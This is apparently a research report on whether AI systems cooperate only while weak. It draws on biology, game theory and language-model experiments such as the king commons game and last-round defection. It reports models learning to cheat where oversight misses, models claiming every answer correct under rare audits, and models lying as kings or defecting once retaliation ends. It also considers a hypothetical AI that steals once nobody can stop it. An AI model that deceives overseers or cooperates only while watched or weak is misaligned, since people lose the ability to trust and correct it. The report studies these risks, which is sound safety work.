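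He considers the objection that plain rule-following is simpler. In his view, simplicity can only decide between policies that earn equal reward, and here the AI has found that undetected rule-breaking earns more. He adds that learning systems handle exceptions easily when reward depends on them. For example, an agent playing Pac-Man can learn that touching ghosts is bad except when they turn blue.

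Byrnes also doubts that traps would remove the desire to break rules. He imagines a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been harshly punished each time. Then a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus outside is about to take the other prisoners to safety abroad. Nobody would expect him to stay behind. Punishment taught him which attempts fail but didn't make him like prison. In this report's terms, his obedience was calculated cooperation, because it lasted only while he was too weak to escape.

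Whether an AI learns to cheat selectively depends on whether it can predict when cheating will go undetected. Suppose that cheating gains 1 point if undetected and loses 1 point if detected, and that oversight misses 5 percent of cases. If the misses are random, cheating loses 0.9 points on average, and the AI does best never to cheat. If the misses all occur in the 5 percent of tasks that have no hidden tests, cheating on those tasks gains 1 point every time, and the AI does best to cheat only there.

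Two experiments in IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* fit this distinction. In the first, harmful and harmless prompts came in different writing styles, and models learned to behave safely in one style and unsafely in the other. In the second, models graded their own answers under occasional audits. When audits were rare, they learned to claim that every answer was correct. If a model can't tell from a task whether it will be audited, it has no reason to be honest on some tasks and dishonest on others, so rare audits make it dishonest on all of them.

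The same distinction applies to a dispute in the comments on Byrnes's post. Byrnes argued that using other AIs as overseers wouldn't solve the problem because they too would make mistakes. A commenter replied that overseers don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the AI in training can't systematically exploit them. Overseers would meet that standard if their mistakes were random, but not if the AI learned to predict them, as it probably will when it is better than its overseers at some task.

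The commenter also pointed out that rewards cover a limited period, currently a short one, so an AI should learn to like secret power-seeking only if it brings reward within that period. Byrnes answered that people make plans far longer than anything they have been rewarded for, citing his ten-year-old's 30-year career plan. Another reader expected the period to lengthen anyway as companies train AIs on longer tasks. Byrnes's answer is most persuasive for the kind of AI he mainly has in mind, which would learn and plan as a brain does. He applies the argument to language models only if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

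Byrnes sees more hope in rewards that also depend on an AI's internal states. One commenter doubted that this avoids the problem, because an AI could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity, and developers would again be hoping that the AI learns the simpler rule. Byrnes agreed in part, because he thinks the argument also applies to some rewards of this kind, such as a reward for curiosity.

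Cooperating only when observed is different from cooperating only when weak, but reward can't distinguish the two as long as every noticed theft is penalized.

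## What does evolution do with a conditional response that is never used?

Biologists face a problem like that of the two cooperation policies. Many organisms can change a trait to suit their surroundings, which biologists call phenotypic plasticity. If the surroundings stop changing, an organism that can still change the trait looks just like one whose trait is fixed. Natural selection acts only on traits that organisms express, so it can't favor either organism for what it would do in other surroundings. Even so, some unused responses have disappeared, while others have lasted for millions of years.

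### The cost of keeping a switch

A conditional response that is never used can disappear because maintaining it takes energy. The bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* forms a tough, dormant spore when food runs out, and about 5 percent of its genome serves this purpose. Where food never runs out, these genes stay inactive, but the bacterium still has to copy them every time it divides. Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon (2026), in *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation*, asked whether the small amount of energy this takes is enough for selection to remove the genes.

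They compared how often deletions and harmless one-letter mutations would spread through a whole population. The ratio is

[2Ns / (1 − e^(−2Ns))] · (deletion rate / substitution rate),

where N is the effective population size and s is the advantage of losing the DNA. One-letter substitutions are nearly three times as common as deletions, so the ratio is about 0.36 if there is no advantage. It passes 1 when s exceeds roughly 1.3/N. In a population of ten million, that is an advantage of about one part in eight million. By their estimates, deleting about 1,000 letters of DNA, the length of a typical gene, saves enough energy to pass this point.

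Laboratory results are less uniform. *Rampant loss of social traits during domestication* cites earlier work in which long culture in a rich medium produced a strain that could no longer make spores, but the paper's own experiment in rich medium produced no such strain. Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues (2025), in *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis*, renewed the nutrients frequently and found that spore production had fallen by the fourth of 11 transfers. The burden of copying DNA could hardly cause a decline that fast. The bacteria were still making spores, and a cell that did so shortly before fresh food arrived was probably outgrown by its neighbors, which would be selection against using the switch rather than against keeping it.

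Fish provide better evidence from the wild. Spence-Jones, Webster and colleagues (2025), in *Is phenotypic plasticity use-it-or-lose-it?*, raised sticklebacks from many populations at a range of salinities. Populations that had recently colonized fresh water tolerated at least as wide a range as before. Over the longer term, most populations lost some of that tolerance. The less flexible populations grew faster in fresh water, so losing the flexibility may have been an advantage.

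A conditional response that lowers fitness can still survive if conditions change often enough. In *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019) simulated organisms whose plasticity reduced their fitness. When the environment changed every 4,000 generations, the population first adapted to each new environment, partly through plasticity, and then lost the plasticity. When it changed every generation, plasticity evolved and stayed, although no individual lived in more than one environment. Rago and colleagues explain this in terms of a learning rate. A population that changes only a little in each environment retains what it acquired in earlier ones, much as a low learning rate should help a fine-tuned language model retain grammar rules it no longer uses.

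### A switch that mutations can break

An unused conditional response can break down even if keeping it does the organism no harm, because selection doesn't remove the mutations that damage it. Parasitic wasps grow up inside other insects and live on their host's fat. Biologists had concluded that the wasps' common ancestor lost the ability to make fat more than 200 million years ago, and that a few species later regained it. *Phenotypic plasticity explains apparent reverse evolution of fat synthesis in parasitic wasps* (Visser, Alborn and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler explanation for one of those species. Its females, even sisters, made fat if they had developed in lean fruit flies, but generally not if they had developed in fat ones. The species had apparently kept a conditional response that earlier tests missed because each used a single kind of host.

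The team then simulated how long such a switch would last. Each wasp inherited two weights and a threshold T, and made fat whenever

w₁ · (fat in the host) + w₂ · (sugars and other nutrients) > T.

This is the same kind of weighted sum as in the two-weight model of cooperation. The simulation started with 10,000 wasps whose switch worked well and put them in fat-rich surroundings, where never making fat is best. In some runs, the population occasionally faced variable conditions in which the switch was useful.

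| How often the switch was useful | Correct decisions in variable conditions, in the long run |
|---|---|
| About every 100 generations | Over 90% |
| About every 1,000 generations | Over 75% |
| Never | 50% |

With occasional use, the switch got worse at first and then recovered, because the population evolved settings that mutations damaged less.

A wasp that never makes fat scores the 50 percent shown in the last row. Mutations therefore didn't leave the wasps making fat at random. Selection kept removing those that made fat in fat-rich surroundings, and the safest settings were presumably far from the threshold, which would keep fat production off in lean surroundings too. The conditional policy decayed into never making fat, because not making fat was the behavior that selection still rewarded. Transfer had a similar effect in the two-weight model.

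*The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis* (2007) estimates how long an unused switch lasts. The number of generations until a population loses it depends mainly on

1 / (m + s/2),

where m is the rate of mutations that break the switch and s is the advantage of being without it. Population size makes surprisingly little difference. If m is one in a million and the switch is free, this comes to a million generations. If losing the switch brings an advantage of just one in 10,000, it comes to about 20,000.

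The paper also considers disasters that kill every individual without the switch. In a large population, the switch lasts at least 100 million generations on average if losing it through disuse would take more than 18 times as long as the average gap between disasters. In the example, one disaster every 55,000 generations would preserve a switch that doesn't reduce fitness, and one about every 1,100 generations would preserve a switch that does.

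### Switches that cost nothing

In the 1950s the biologist Conrad Waddington popularized the idea that organisms first cope with a new environment with a plastic response, which is eventually replaced as genes evolve that produce the same trait in any environment. Scheiner, Barfield and Holt (2017), in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV. Genetic assimilation, the Baldwin effect*, tested this idea in simulations. They gave each individual 10 genes with a fixed effect on a trait and 10 whose effect depended on the environment, changed the environment once, and followed the population for 500 generations.

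When plasticity carried no penalty, it usually increased during the first 25 generations and then persisted. Selection did not favor fixed genes over plastic ones, because both produced the same trait. When plasticity carried a fitness penalty or made the trait less accurate, fixed genes took over, but generally only after hundreds of generations. Scheiner and colleagues doubt that many natural environments stay stable for that long. They also note that researchers have found little evidence of such penalties in multicellular organisms, except under very stressful conditions.

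The plastic genes in this model are always in use because they help produce the trait in the new environment, so the model matches calculated cooperation better than it matches an explicit rule. A weak AI may cooperate because it has taken its weakness into account or because cooperation is fixed. If both routes work equally well and the calculation carries no penalty, there is no training pressure to replace one with the other.

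Plasticity can also be useful when the environment never changes. In simulations by Romero-Mujalli, Fuchs and colleagues (*Emergence of phenotypic plasticity through epigenetic mechanisms*, 2024), plasticity stayed above zero in constant environments unless it reduced fitness too much. It let developing individuals correct a poor match between their inherited traits and their surroundings.

The African rainforest butterfly *Bicyclus sanaos* shows both outcomes. Its ancestors left the savannah about 10 million years ago. Its savannah relatives have large eyespots on their wings in the wet season, probably to draw predators' attacks away from the body, and small ones in the dry season, when they need to hide among dead leaves. The temperature during larval and pupal development determines which form they take. In the forest, the vegetation stays green all year, and most *B. sanaos* adults have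 large eyespots in every season.

Oostra, Brakefield and colleagues (2014), in *On the fate of seasonally plastic traits in a rainforest butterfly*, raised *B. sanaos* at 19, 23 and 27 °C. Cooler conditions produced smaller eyespots, and the response was as strong as in the savannah species *B. anynana*. But *B. sanaos* had lost another seasonal response. Female *B. anynana* that develop in warm conditions put more of their weight into the abdomen, which prepares them to lay eggs early, whereas temperature did not affect this allocation in *B. sanaos*. The same hormones control both responses in *B. anynana*, so evolution can apparently separate responses that once had a common control.

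Oostra and colleagues suggest that selection removed the abdomen response because an occasional cool spell would have reduced the number of eggs a female could lay. The eyespot response may have persisted because it did little harm or still has some use in the forest. It may also be hard to remove, since breeders failed to reduce it in *B. anynana* by artificial selection. The comparison involves only two species. Small eyespots also occasionally appear in the forest, so the eyespot response may sometimes have been used.

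### Tit-for-tat among cooperators

Game theorists have studied a similar tie in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move, so its cooperation depends on the partner's conduct rather than the partner's power. Among cooperators it never retaliates, so it behaves exactly like a player that always cooperates.

Suppose that cooperating costs a player 1 and gives its partner 3, and that after each round the two meet again with a probability of 0.9, for an average of 10 rounds. The expected totals for the player named on the left are:

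| | Against always cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| Always defect | 30 | 3 | 0 |

Without defectors, unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players earn the same payoffs, so only chance changes their shares of the population. Biologists call this neutral drift. If one player in a population of N cooperates unconditionally and the rest use tit-for-tat, that player's descendants have a 1 in N chance of eventually taking over. Unconditional cooperators would have an advantage if players occasionally defected by mistake, because one accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players sets off a long series of retaliations.

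Defectors benefit from this drift. A rare defector earns 3 from each tit-for-tat player and 30 from each unconditional cooperator, while those players earn 20 from each other. Defectors therefore do better once fewer than 37 percent of the players use tit-for-tat, and they spread at the expense of the unconditional cooperators. Once the unconditional cooperators are gone, tit-for-tat can recover if more than about 6 percent of the remaining players use it. Otherwise, everyone ends up defecting.

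If complexity lowers payoffs, steady selection for the simpler rule replaces the drift. Ariel Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, modeled strategies as machines and measured their complexity by the number of internal states. Always cooperate needs only one state, while tit-for-tat needs a second for retaliating. If each state lowers a player's payoff even slightly, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to drop the retaliation state, so two tit-for-tat players are no longer in equilibrium. Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that in equilibrium each machine uses every one of its states at some point in the game.

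Retaliation can therefore survive only if players sometimes use it. In *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson (1992) discuss a machine that begins by defecting and changes its move whenever its partner defects. Two such machines both defect once and then cooperate forever. An unconditional cooperator can't take advantage of this, because it never defects and so the machine defects against it in every round. With the payoffs above, a constant defector averages 1.5 per round against the machine, less than the 2 that the machines get from each other.

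A few defectors would also keep ordinary tit-for-tat in the population, so retaliation, like the wasps' switch, can survive even if it is used very rarely. Suppose each extra state lowers a strategy's payoff by 0.01 per partner. Tit-for-tat has one more state than unconditional cooperation, but it scores 9 more against a defector, so it does better overall if more than one partner in 900 is a defector.

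Tit-for-tat's readiness to retaliate protects a population even when it is never used, because it makes defection unprofitable. A weakness gate lacks this benefit, because a weak AI's readiness to defect later deters nobody if nobody knows about it.

### When it pays not to check

Sometimes a player does better by not finding out how much it could gain from defecting. *Cooperate without looking* (Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak, 2015) analyzes a game in which the size of that gain is hidden in an envelope. In each round, the player may look inside before choosing whether to cooperate. The partner can see whether the player looked and can end the relationship.

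Suppose the player gains 1 from each round of cooperation and the relationship lasts 10 rounds on average, so cooperating without looking at the temptation to defect is worth 10. The temptation is usually 2, but in 5 percent of rounds it is 50. A player who looked would defect whenever it saw the 50. If that would do the partner enough harm, the partner does best to leave anyone who looks, even if they then cooperate. Looking therefore ends the relationship, so a player who looks might as well defect and take the temptation, which is worth 4.4 on average, less than the 10 from not looking.

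An AI that checks how much power it has is doing the equivalent of looking in the envelope. If the accounts assistant never works out whether it could get away with theft, it will keep paying the right bills after the handover. But not looking benefits a player only because its partner can notice a look and leave. People lose that leverage over an AI that no longer needs them. To train the assistant not to look, developers would have to reward how it decides as well as what it does. Not looking is also harder for an AI that plans, because it already estimates how people will respond.

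Uncertainty can favor generosity too. In *Evolution of Direct Reciprocity under Uncertainty Can Explain Human Generosity in One-Shot Encounters*, Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow and colleagues (2011) simulated agents that had only unreliable cues about whether they would meet a partner again. The agents evolved to cooperate even when they had evidence that the encounter was one-shot. With the payoffs in the table, defecting against a tit-for-tat partner gains 1 if the two never meet again but loses 17 if the relationship continues. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of a continuing relationship is above about 6 percent.

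An AI that isn't sure whether people can still stop it faces a similar choice. If it cooperates only because it is unsure, it will stop cooperating once it is sure.

### Reciprocity between unequal partners

Unequal power makes reciprocity harder to sustain, even when both sides expect to meet again. Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, define power as the ability to give a partner a larger or smaller benefit. Cooperating costs everyone c, but a strong player gives its partner (1 + α)b and a weak one gives (1 − α)b, where α measures the inequality. Tit-for-tat is stable against constant defection only if the probability w of meeting again satisfies

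w > c / ((1 − α)b).

The strong player has less incentive to cooperate because it gives more than it gets. If b = 1 and c = 0.4, reciprocity between equals is stable when w exceeds 0.4. At α = 0.5, the strong player gains 0.1 from each round of mutual cooperation, compared with 1.1 for the weak one, and w has to exceed 0.8. From α = 0.6 upward, the strong player gains nothing from mutual cooperation, so reciprocity can't be stable however often the two meet.

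The team also let players respond differently depending on who was stronger. Each player was strong in some meetings and weak in others. A player's rule set either tit-for-tat or constant defection separately for equal, stronger and weaker partners, which gives eight possible rules. The rule closest to a weakness gate uses tit-for-tat with equals and stronger partners but always defects against weaker ones.

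Exploiting weaker partners was never a stable rule in the prisoner's dilemma, because the exploiter gains once and then the partner retaliates. In finite populations, rules that ignored power nearly always won. Players defected against everyone when repeat meetings were rare, and used tit-for-tat with everyone when repeat meetings were common.

The result was different in the snowdrift game, in which two people need to clear a road and each would rather do all the work than stay stuck. The rule of exploiting weaker partners won when the chance of meeting again was low to moderate, and tit-for-tat with everyone took over when the chance was higher. Under the exploiting rule, the difference in power determines who does the work, and both players prefer that to neither doing it. Making cooperation depend on power can therefore be an advantage when it helps partners choose opposite roles, even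 if checking power has no benefit or drawback of its own.

Even the strong players in this model can face retaliation in later rounds, but an AI that nobody could stop would not. For such an AI, every encounter is effectively the last, as if w were zero, so reciprocity gives a calculating player no reason to cooperate.

Colnaghi and colleagues cite experiments in which people with less to gain from cooperation were more tempted to defect, as the model predicts. But differences in other kinds of power can increase cooperation, as they did in one modified prisoner's dilemma where players differed in how effectively they could punish each other.

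### Where gradient descent differs from evolution

In the repeated game, defectors spread because they leave more offspring when their partners never retaliate. Gradient descent usually trains a single network rather than a population of competing variants, so an AI that always cooperates with its users does not help a treacherous version of itself multiply. Training can still favor defection if developers train a model in games against copies of itself, because the model can get more reward by exploiting partners that always cooperate.

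Weight decay and the noise in gradient updates are roughly analogous to mutation. But mutations affect used and unused genes alike, whereas the gradient in the two-weight model never changes a power weight whose feature is always zero. In a large network the same weights serve many purposes, so training can damage an unused gate while improving something else. Training creates less pressure than evolution to remove the gate, because a network of fixed size performs the same multiplications whether or not they are useful.

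The wasps, the butterfly and the bacteria also inherited switches that selection had built when their ancestors needed them. An AI rewarded only in contexts where it is weak has no such history, unless pretraining on human writing supplied one. The biological evidence is therefore most relevant to a gate left behind by pretraining, which might last a long time. None of these studies shows selection building a switch for conditions that a lineage had never met, which is mildly reassuring if fine-tuning would have to create an explicit rule from scratch. Calculated cooperation relies on the same predictions as the AI's ordinary planning, so it is more like a response that shares its controls with something the animal still needs.

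## Do current language models cooperate less when they hold more power?

In simulated games, some language models take more for themselves when they hold more power, while others take the same or less. The most dramatic result is that cooperation collapses in groups with a "king". This result exaggerates how much power changes a model's behavior, because a king can ruin the game in a single move and the weaker players often start the collapse. A cleaner test is whether a model still cooperates in the last round, when its partner can no longer retaliate. In that test, some companies' models keep cooperating while others' stop.

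### A shared pool with a king

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of the same model share a pool of money for up to 12 simulated months. The pool starts at $120. Each month the agents choose how much to take, up to $30 each, and whatever they leave doubles, up to $120. If they leave less than $12, the pool is gone. If each agent takes $15 a month, the pool returns to $120 every month.

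An agent's payoff for the month is

(amount it takes) / 3 + (amount all four leave) / 4.

An agent that takes one more dollar gains 33 cents and loses 25, for a net profit of about 8 cents. Each of the other three agents loses 25 cents.

Other versions of the game give one agent more power. In one, a boss moves last, after seeing what the three workers took, but has the same $30 limit. In another, a king moves last and may take everything the three peasants left. In the harshest version, the king also first tells the peasants the size of the pool and may lie about it.

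Borah ran every version five times with each of eleven models. Groups of equals kept the pool alive for all 12 months in about 95 percent of runs. On average, the share of runs that survived was 34.5 percent lower with a boss, 72.7 percent lower with a king, and 87.3 percent lower with a king who could misreport the pool. The models differed enormously, as these eight show:

| Model | Runs survived: equals | With a boss | With a king | Boss's share | King's share |
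|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 35% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 36% | 26% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 18% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 37% | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 36% | 40% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 49% | 96% |

The last two columns show the share the leader took of the money still in the pool, averaged over the months played. For comparison, an agent who takes $15 after three others have each taken $15 takes 20 percent of what they left.

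### Who empties the pool?

The survival figures are a poor measure of how a model's disposition changes with power, because an equally greedy model does more damage as king. A king can end the game in the first month, but if one of four equals takes the maximum of $30 while the others take $15 each, the remaining $45 grows to $90 and the group has time to adjust.

Emptying the pool early is also bad for the king. Suppose the peasants take $12 each month, leaving $84. A king who takes all of it in the first month earns $28 and then nothing. A king who takes $24 each month keeps the pool full and earns $23 a month. If this second king takes everything in the twelfth and last month, he earns $281 in total, ten times as much as the first. A selfish king who planned ahead would therefore preserve the pool for eleven months, just as a kind one would.

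Many of the early collapses came from poor planning. GPT-4o-mini, playing king, compared its payoffs for the current month only and took $72 of the $78 available. It called the remaining $6 a reasonable amount for the pool to regenerate from, although that was below the collapse threshold. On a separate test, the same model picked a sustainable amount every time. Llama-3.3-70B's peasants tried to cooperate but misjudged a shrinking pool. In one run, three peasants took $15 each and the king took $60, which left $15 to grow to $30. The peasants then took $9 each, and the pool collapsed.

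GPT-5's leaders took almost the same share as boss and as king, but the survival rate fell from 100 percent under bosses to zero under kings because the weaker agents behaved differently. With a boss, GPT-5's workers first took more than a sustainable share in the twelfth month. With a king, its peasants did so before the end of the second month on average. They reasoned that the king might take whatever they left, so the safest choice was to take the maximum. A policy of cooperating only when weak would produce the opposite pattern, with the weak cooperating and the strong defecting.

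Gemini 3.1 Flash departed even further from that pattern. Its peasants took more than a sustainable share of the pool every month, while its king did so in only one month of twelve. Its king took less than half the share its boss had. Greater power didn't make the model greedier, though the king's restraint may not have been generosity, since the king also profits from a full pool.

The leader's share is also an imperfect measure, because a boss can't take more than $30. When the workers are restrained, $30 is roughly a third of what they leave, and six of the eleven models' bosses averaged between 34 and 38 percent. Mistral Large 3 might have taken the whole pool as boss if the rules had allowed it. If so, it took more as king because it was allowed to, rather than because the added power made it greedier.

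GPT-4o gives better evidence of a real change, because as boss it took well below the limit. It took roughly $5 to $10 in most months as boss and roughly $15 to $20 as king, an amount it could also have taken as boss. More power made GPT-4o take more, but never enough to endanger the pool.

Borah also had two people read 360 samples of the models' written reasoning and label each one as concerned with the group or with the agent's own payoff. In most cases, leaders' reasoning was more self-interested than that of the agents below them. When GPT-5 led, its group-minded reasoning fell from 80 percent of samples as boss to 25 percent as king, although it took the same share in both roles. GPT-4o's rose from 78 to 90 percent, even though it took more as king. Each of these figures rests on about ten samples, and what a model writes before it acts may not determine the action.

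A model told that it is a king might imitate the kings it has read about. To check this, Borah reran the king game with the labels "Agent A" and "Agent D". GPT-4o-mini's leader still took nearly everything, while GPT-4o's still took 30 percent and the pool survived in all five runs. The word "king" therefore didn't cause this behavior in these two models. They could still have been imitating rulers, since a model can recognize a ruler from the description of what the agent is allowed to do.

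The king's power to misreport the pool had a separate effect. In the six models that Borah analyzed in detail, kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 months. GPT-4o's kings did so every time, and their group-minded reasoning fell from 90 to 50 percent. But the instructions stated outright that the announcement didn't have to be true, and a model may have taken this as permission to bluff. Kings that lied also weren't always greedy. In one run, o3 announced $80 when the pool held $120, then took nothing.

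### How people behave as kings

The design comes from *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011), which reports an experiment with 280 students at two American universities. A computer assigned the students to groups of four, and each group played only once. In the pool game, a boss made no significant difference to what groups earned, but a king lowered their earnings sharply, partly because the peasants left significantly less in the pool than equals did. People and GPT-5 thus responded to a king in a similar way.

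Cox and colleagues also ran a version in which the players start with their own money and choose how much to put into a group fund. The possible payoffs are the same as in the pool game, and a king can again take what the others have left for the group. Kings took an average of 63 cents from the fund, compared with $18.16 from the pool. The researchers attribute the gap to reciprocity, because money in the fund is a gift from the peasants, whereas the pool started full and the peasants could only take from it. A later paper, *Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Cox, Ostrom and colleagues, 2012), also reports that unequal power did more damage when people took from a common pool than when they contributed to a common fund.

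An AI that behaves well as a king in one setting might therefore behave badly in another where it has just as much power. Borah tested only the pool version, the one where human kings took the most.

Borah concludes that GPT-4o behaved most like the human kings, because it took an average of $17.40 in its first month and they took $18.16. This comparison is probably wrong. Cox and colleagues plot $30 minus the king's withdrawal, so the $18.16 seems to be only the amount kings took above everyone else's $30 limit. They would then have taken about $48 in total, roughly two thirds of what the peasants had left. The human kings also had no second month to consider, so the fairer comparison is with GPT-4o's last month, when it took about $75.

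### When the partner can no longer retaliate

Peasants have some leverage over a king until the last month, because they can respond to a greedy king by taking more themselves. In one run, o3 played the boss and decided against taking the maximum, partly because the workers might respond this way. In the last month nobody can respond, and there is no future pool to protect.

GPT-4o's kings changed course at that point. In the eleventh month, the king took about $15 and explained that restraint kept the pool healthy. In the twelfth, it took about $75 and wrote, "This is the final month, so there is no need to consider sustainability". GPT-4o was the most cooperative model in the study by the survival figures, but it was also a clear example of calculated cooperation.

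However, power didn't trigger the change. GPT-4o's peasants gave the same reason for taking more in the last month, and equals seem to have taken more then too. Groups of equals earned exactly $920 in every run with Llama-3.3-70B, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, which is the total for a group whose members take $15 each for eleven months and $30 each in the twelfth. Borah also reports that equals in these three models took more than a sustainable share 8.3 percent of the time, or one month in twelve.

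Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, measured last-round behavior in many more models, testing 25 of them on 38 games, ten of which were about cooperation. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. The models knew from the start that they would play ten rounds.

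| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at least 54 percent of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. This pattern fits a calculating player's best strategy against a partner that copies its last move, which is to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect. That strategy earns 32 points. Cooperating in all ten rounds earns 30, and so does defecting in the last two, because the partner retaliates in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56 percent of the time overall, and GPT-4.1 did so 54 percent of the time. An evaluator who saw only those averages would have no reason to expect either model to almost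 completely stop cooperating once its partner could no longer retaliate.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth and last round, the same rate as in the round before. People usually cooperate only 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round of such games, according to the studies that Affonso cites. Opus and the other most advanced models played only against simple programs, such as one that always defects and one that copies its partner. Over all rounds, Opus cooperated 93 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 5 percent after its partner had defected, so most of its defections in the last round were probably replies to a partner's defection.

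He suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may merely have failed to reason backward from the end of the game. A habit of copying the partner's last move would produce the same numbers, because a model with that habit would cooperate in the last round if its partner had just cooperated, whether or not it valued cooperation. The habit might not persist in situations where there is no previous move to copy.

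An equally plausible but milder reading of Gemini 3 Pro's behavior is that it was just trying to win a game. Its opponents were programs, the stakes were points, and the rules made clear how to score well. Someone who plays the last round of a board game ruthlessly may still be a reliable business partner. Gemini 3 Pro evidently can make its cooperation depend on whether retaliation is possible, and it did so without being told to. This doesn't show whether it would do the same to a person with real money at stake.

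The percentages also have technical limits. One of Affonso's charts labels them as prisoner's dilemma results, but according to his methods section they combine all the ten-round cooperation games. In some of these, restraint can benefit a player even in the last round, as in a shared-resource game where everyone gets nothing if the total harvest is too large. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro also faced each opponent only once per game, which leaves 72 games for Opus 4.6 and 61 for Gemini 3 Pro. Those samples are still more than large enough to establish the difference between 57 percent and zero.

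In a last round, the model is like an independent AI in that its partner can no longer punish it or withhold anything it needs. But the model doesn't gain any new ability. In terms of calculated cooperation, the last round lowers the value of continuing to cooperate without raising the gain from defection or the chance that it succeeds. The king in Borah's last month faces no later punishment and can also take far more than anyone else. Nobody has yet run that game with Opus 4.6, the model for which the result would be most informative.

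### Does more reasoning mean less cooperation?

If models cooperate out of habit, teaching them to reason at length might lead them to notice when they would gain by defecting. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a game in which each received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 percent and its members shared it equally. In a group of seven, a player got back about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed, so the selfish choice was to contribute nothing.

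Models trained to reason before answering mostly contributed less. OpenAI's o1-mini gave an average of 5.4 tokens and o1-preview gave 9.2, while four ordinary chat models gave between 13.7 and 18.7. People in the original experiment gave 18.3. Players could also choose between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group where nobody could. Llama-3.3-70B chose the first group almost every time, but o1-mini chose it only 28 percent of the time, usually joining the group where others had no such power over it.

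The same study also contains evidence that reasoning itself does not explain the low contributions. When the researchers ran another reasoning model, o3-mini, at three levels of effort, its average contribution rose with effort from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6, although behavior at the highest level varied a lot. In Affonso's data, switching on extended thinking made little difference within a model. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 percent of the time without it and 39.3 percent with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent without it and 26.5 percent with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated somewhat more than its chat model V3. The low contributions of o1-mini may therefore be due more to how OpenAI trained it than to the extra thinking.

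Reasoning seems to change how models respond to someone else's power. In Borah's king game, the peasants played by o3 reasoned that the king could take whatever they left, and concluded they should take $30 each. One of o4-mini's peasants reasoned backward from the last month and predicted that everyone would take the maximum from the start. This reasoning is sound if the king is selfish, but it causes a collapse even when he would have shown restraint. GPT-4o's peasants made no such assumption, took $12 each, and did much better.

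### Present behavior and its causes

These results don't show whether training is biased toward conditional or unconditional cooperation. Testing that would require models whose training held power constant, and we don't know that any model in these studies was trained that way. All of them learned from human writing, which contains many stories about kings, bosses and betrayals. Their later training may also have included negotiations, competitive games, or examples of how an AI should behave when it has authority over people. A model that takes the pool when it is king might have learned to do so from history books or from being rewarded for winning, and a model that holds back might have been trained on very similar cases.

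Affonso's comparison of successive models suggests that training content strongly affects cooperation. Among OpenAI's small models, average cooperation fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's fast models, it rose from 8.3 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. A simplicity bias common to all large networks trained by gradient descent could hardly have pushed the two families in opposite directions. If such a bias exists, differences in data and rewards outweighed it here. Because cooperation changed so much between successive models, it is also risky to extend the findings to the models of late 2026. The newest models in either study are from the generation of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

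The power in these games is also fictional. A model that plays a king can take points from other copies of itself, but its developer can still retrain it or switch it off. A model that cooperates only when it is weak might respond to the role described in the prompt or to its real situation. In the first case, it would defect as king, and Borah's game could reveal this. In the second, playing a king would give it no new reason to defect. It might treat the game as a puzzle, or behave well because the game looks like a test. Good behavior by a fictional king is therefore weak evidence that a model would behave well with real power.

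Researchers could learn more about causes by running the king game on one model at several stages of training. If the pretrained network already took more as king than the $30 limit allows a boss, and fine-tuning didn't change that difference, the model's weakness-dependent cooperation probably came from human writing. If the difference appeared only after reinforcement learning, researchers would look first at the tasks the developer rewarded.

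## Can varying power during training favor the unconditional policy?

Developers can add training episodes in which the AI holds power over people and reward cooperation there too, so that a policy of cooperating only when weak earns less reward. Experimenters corrected the CoinRun agent in a similar way, by moving the coin. The added episodes rule out any policy that switches to defection within the range of power that training covers. They can't rule out a policy that switches above that range, or one that defects only when the AI's power is real.

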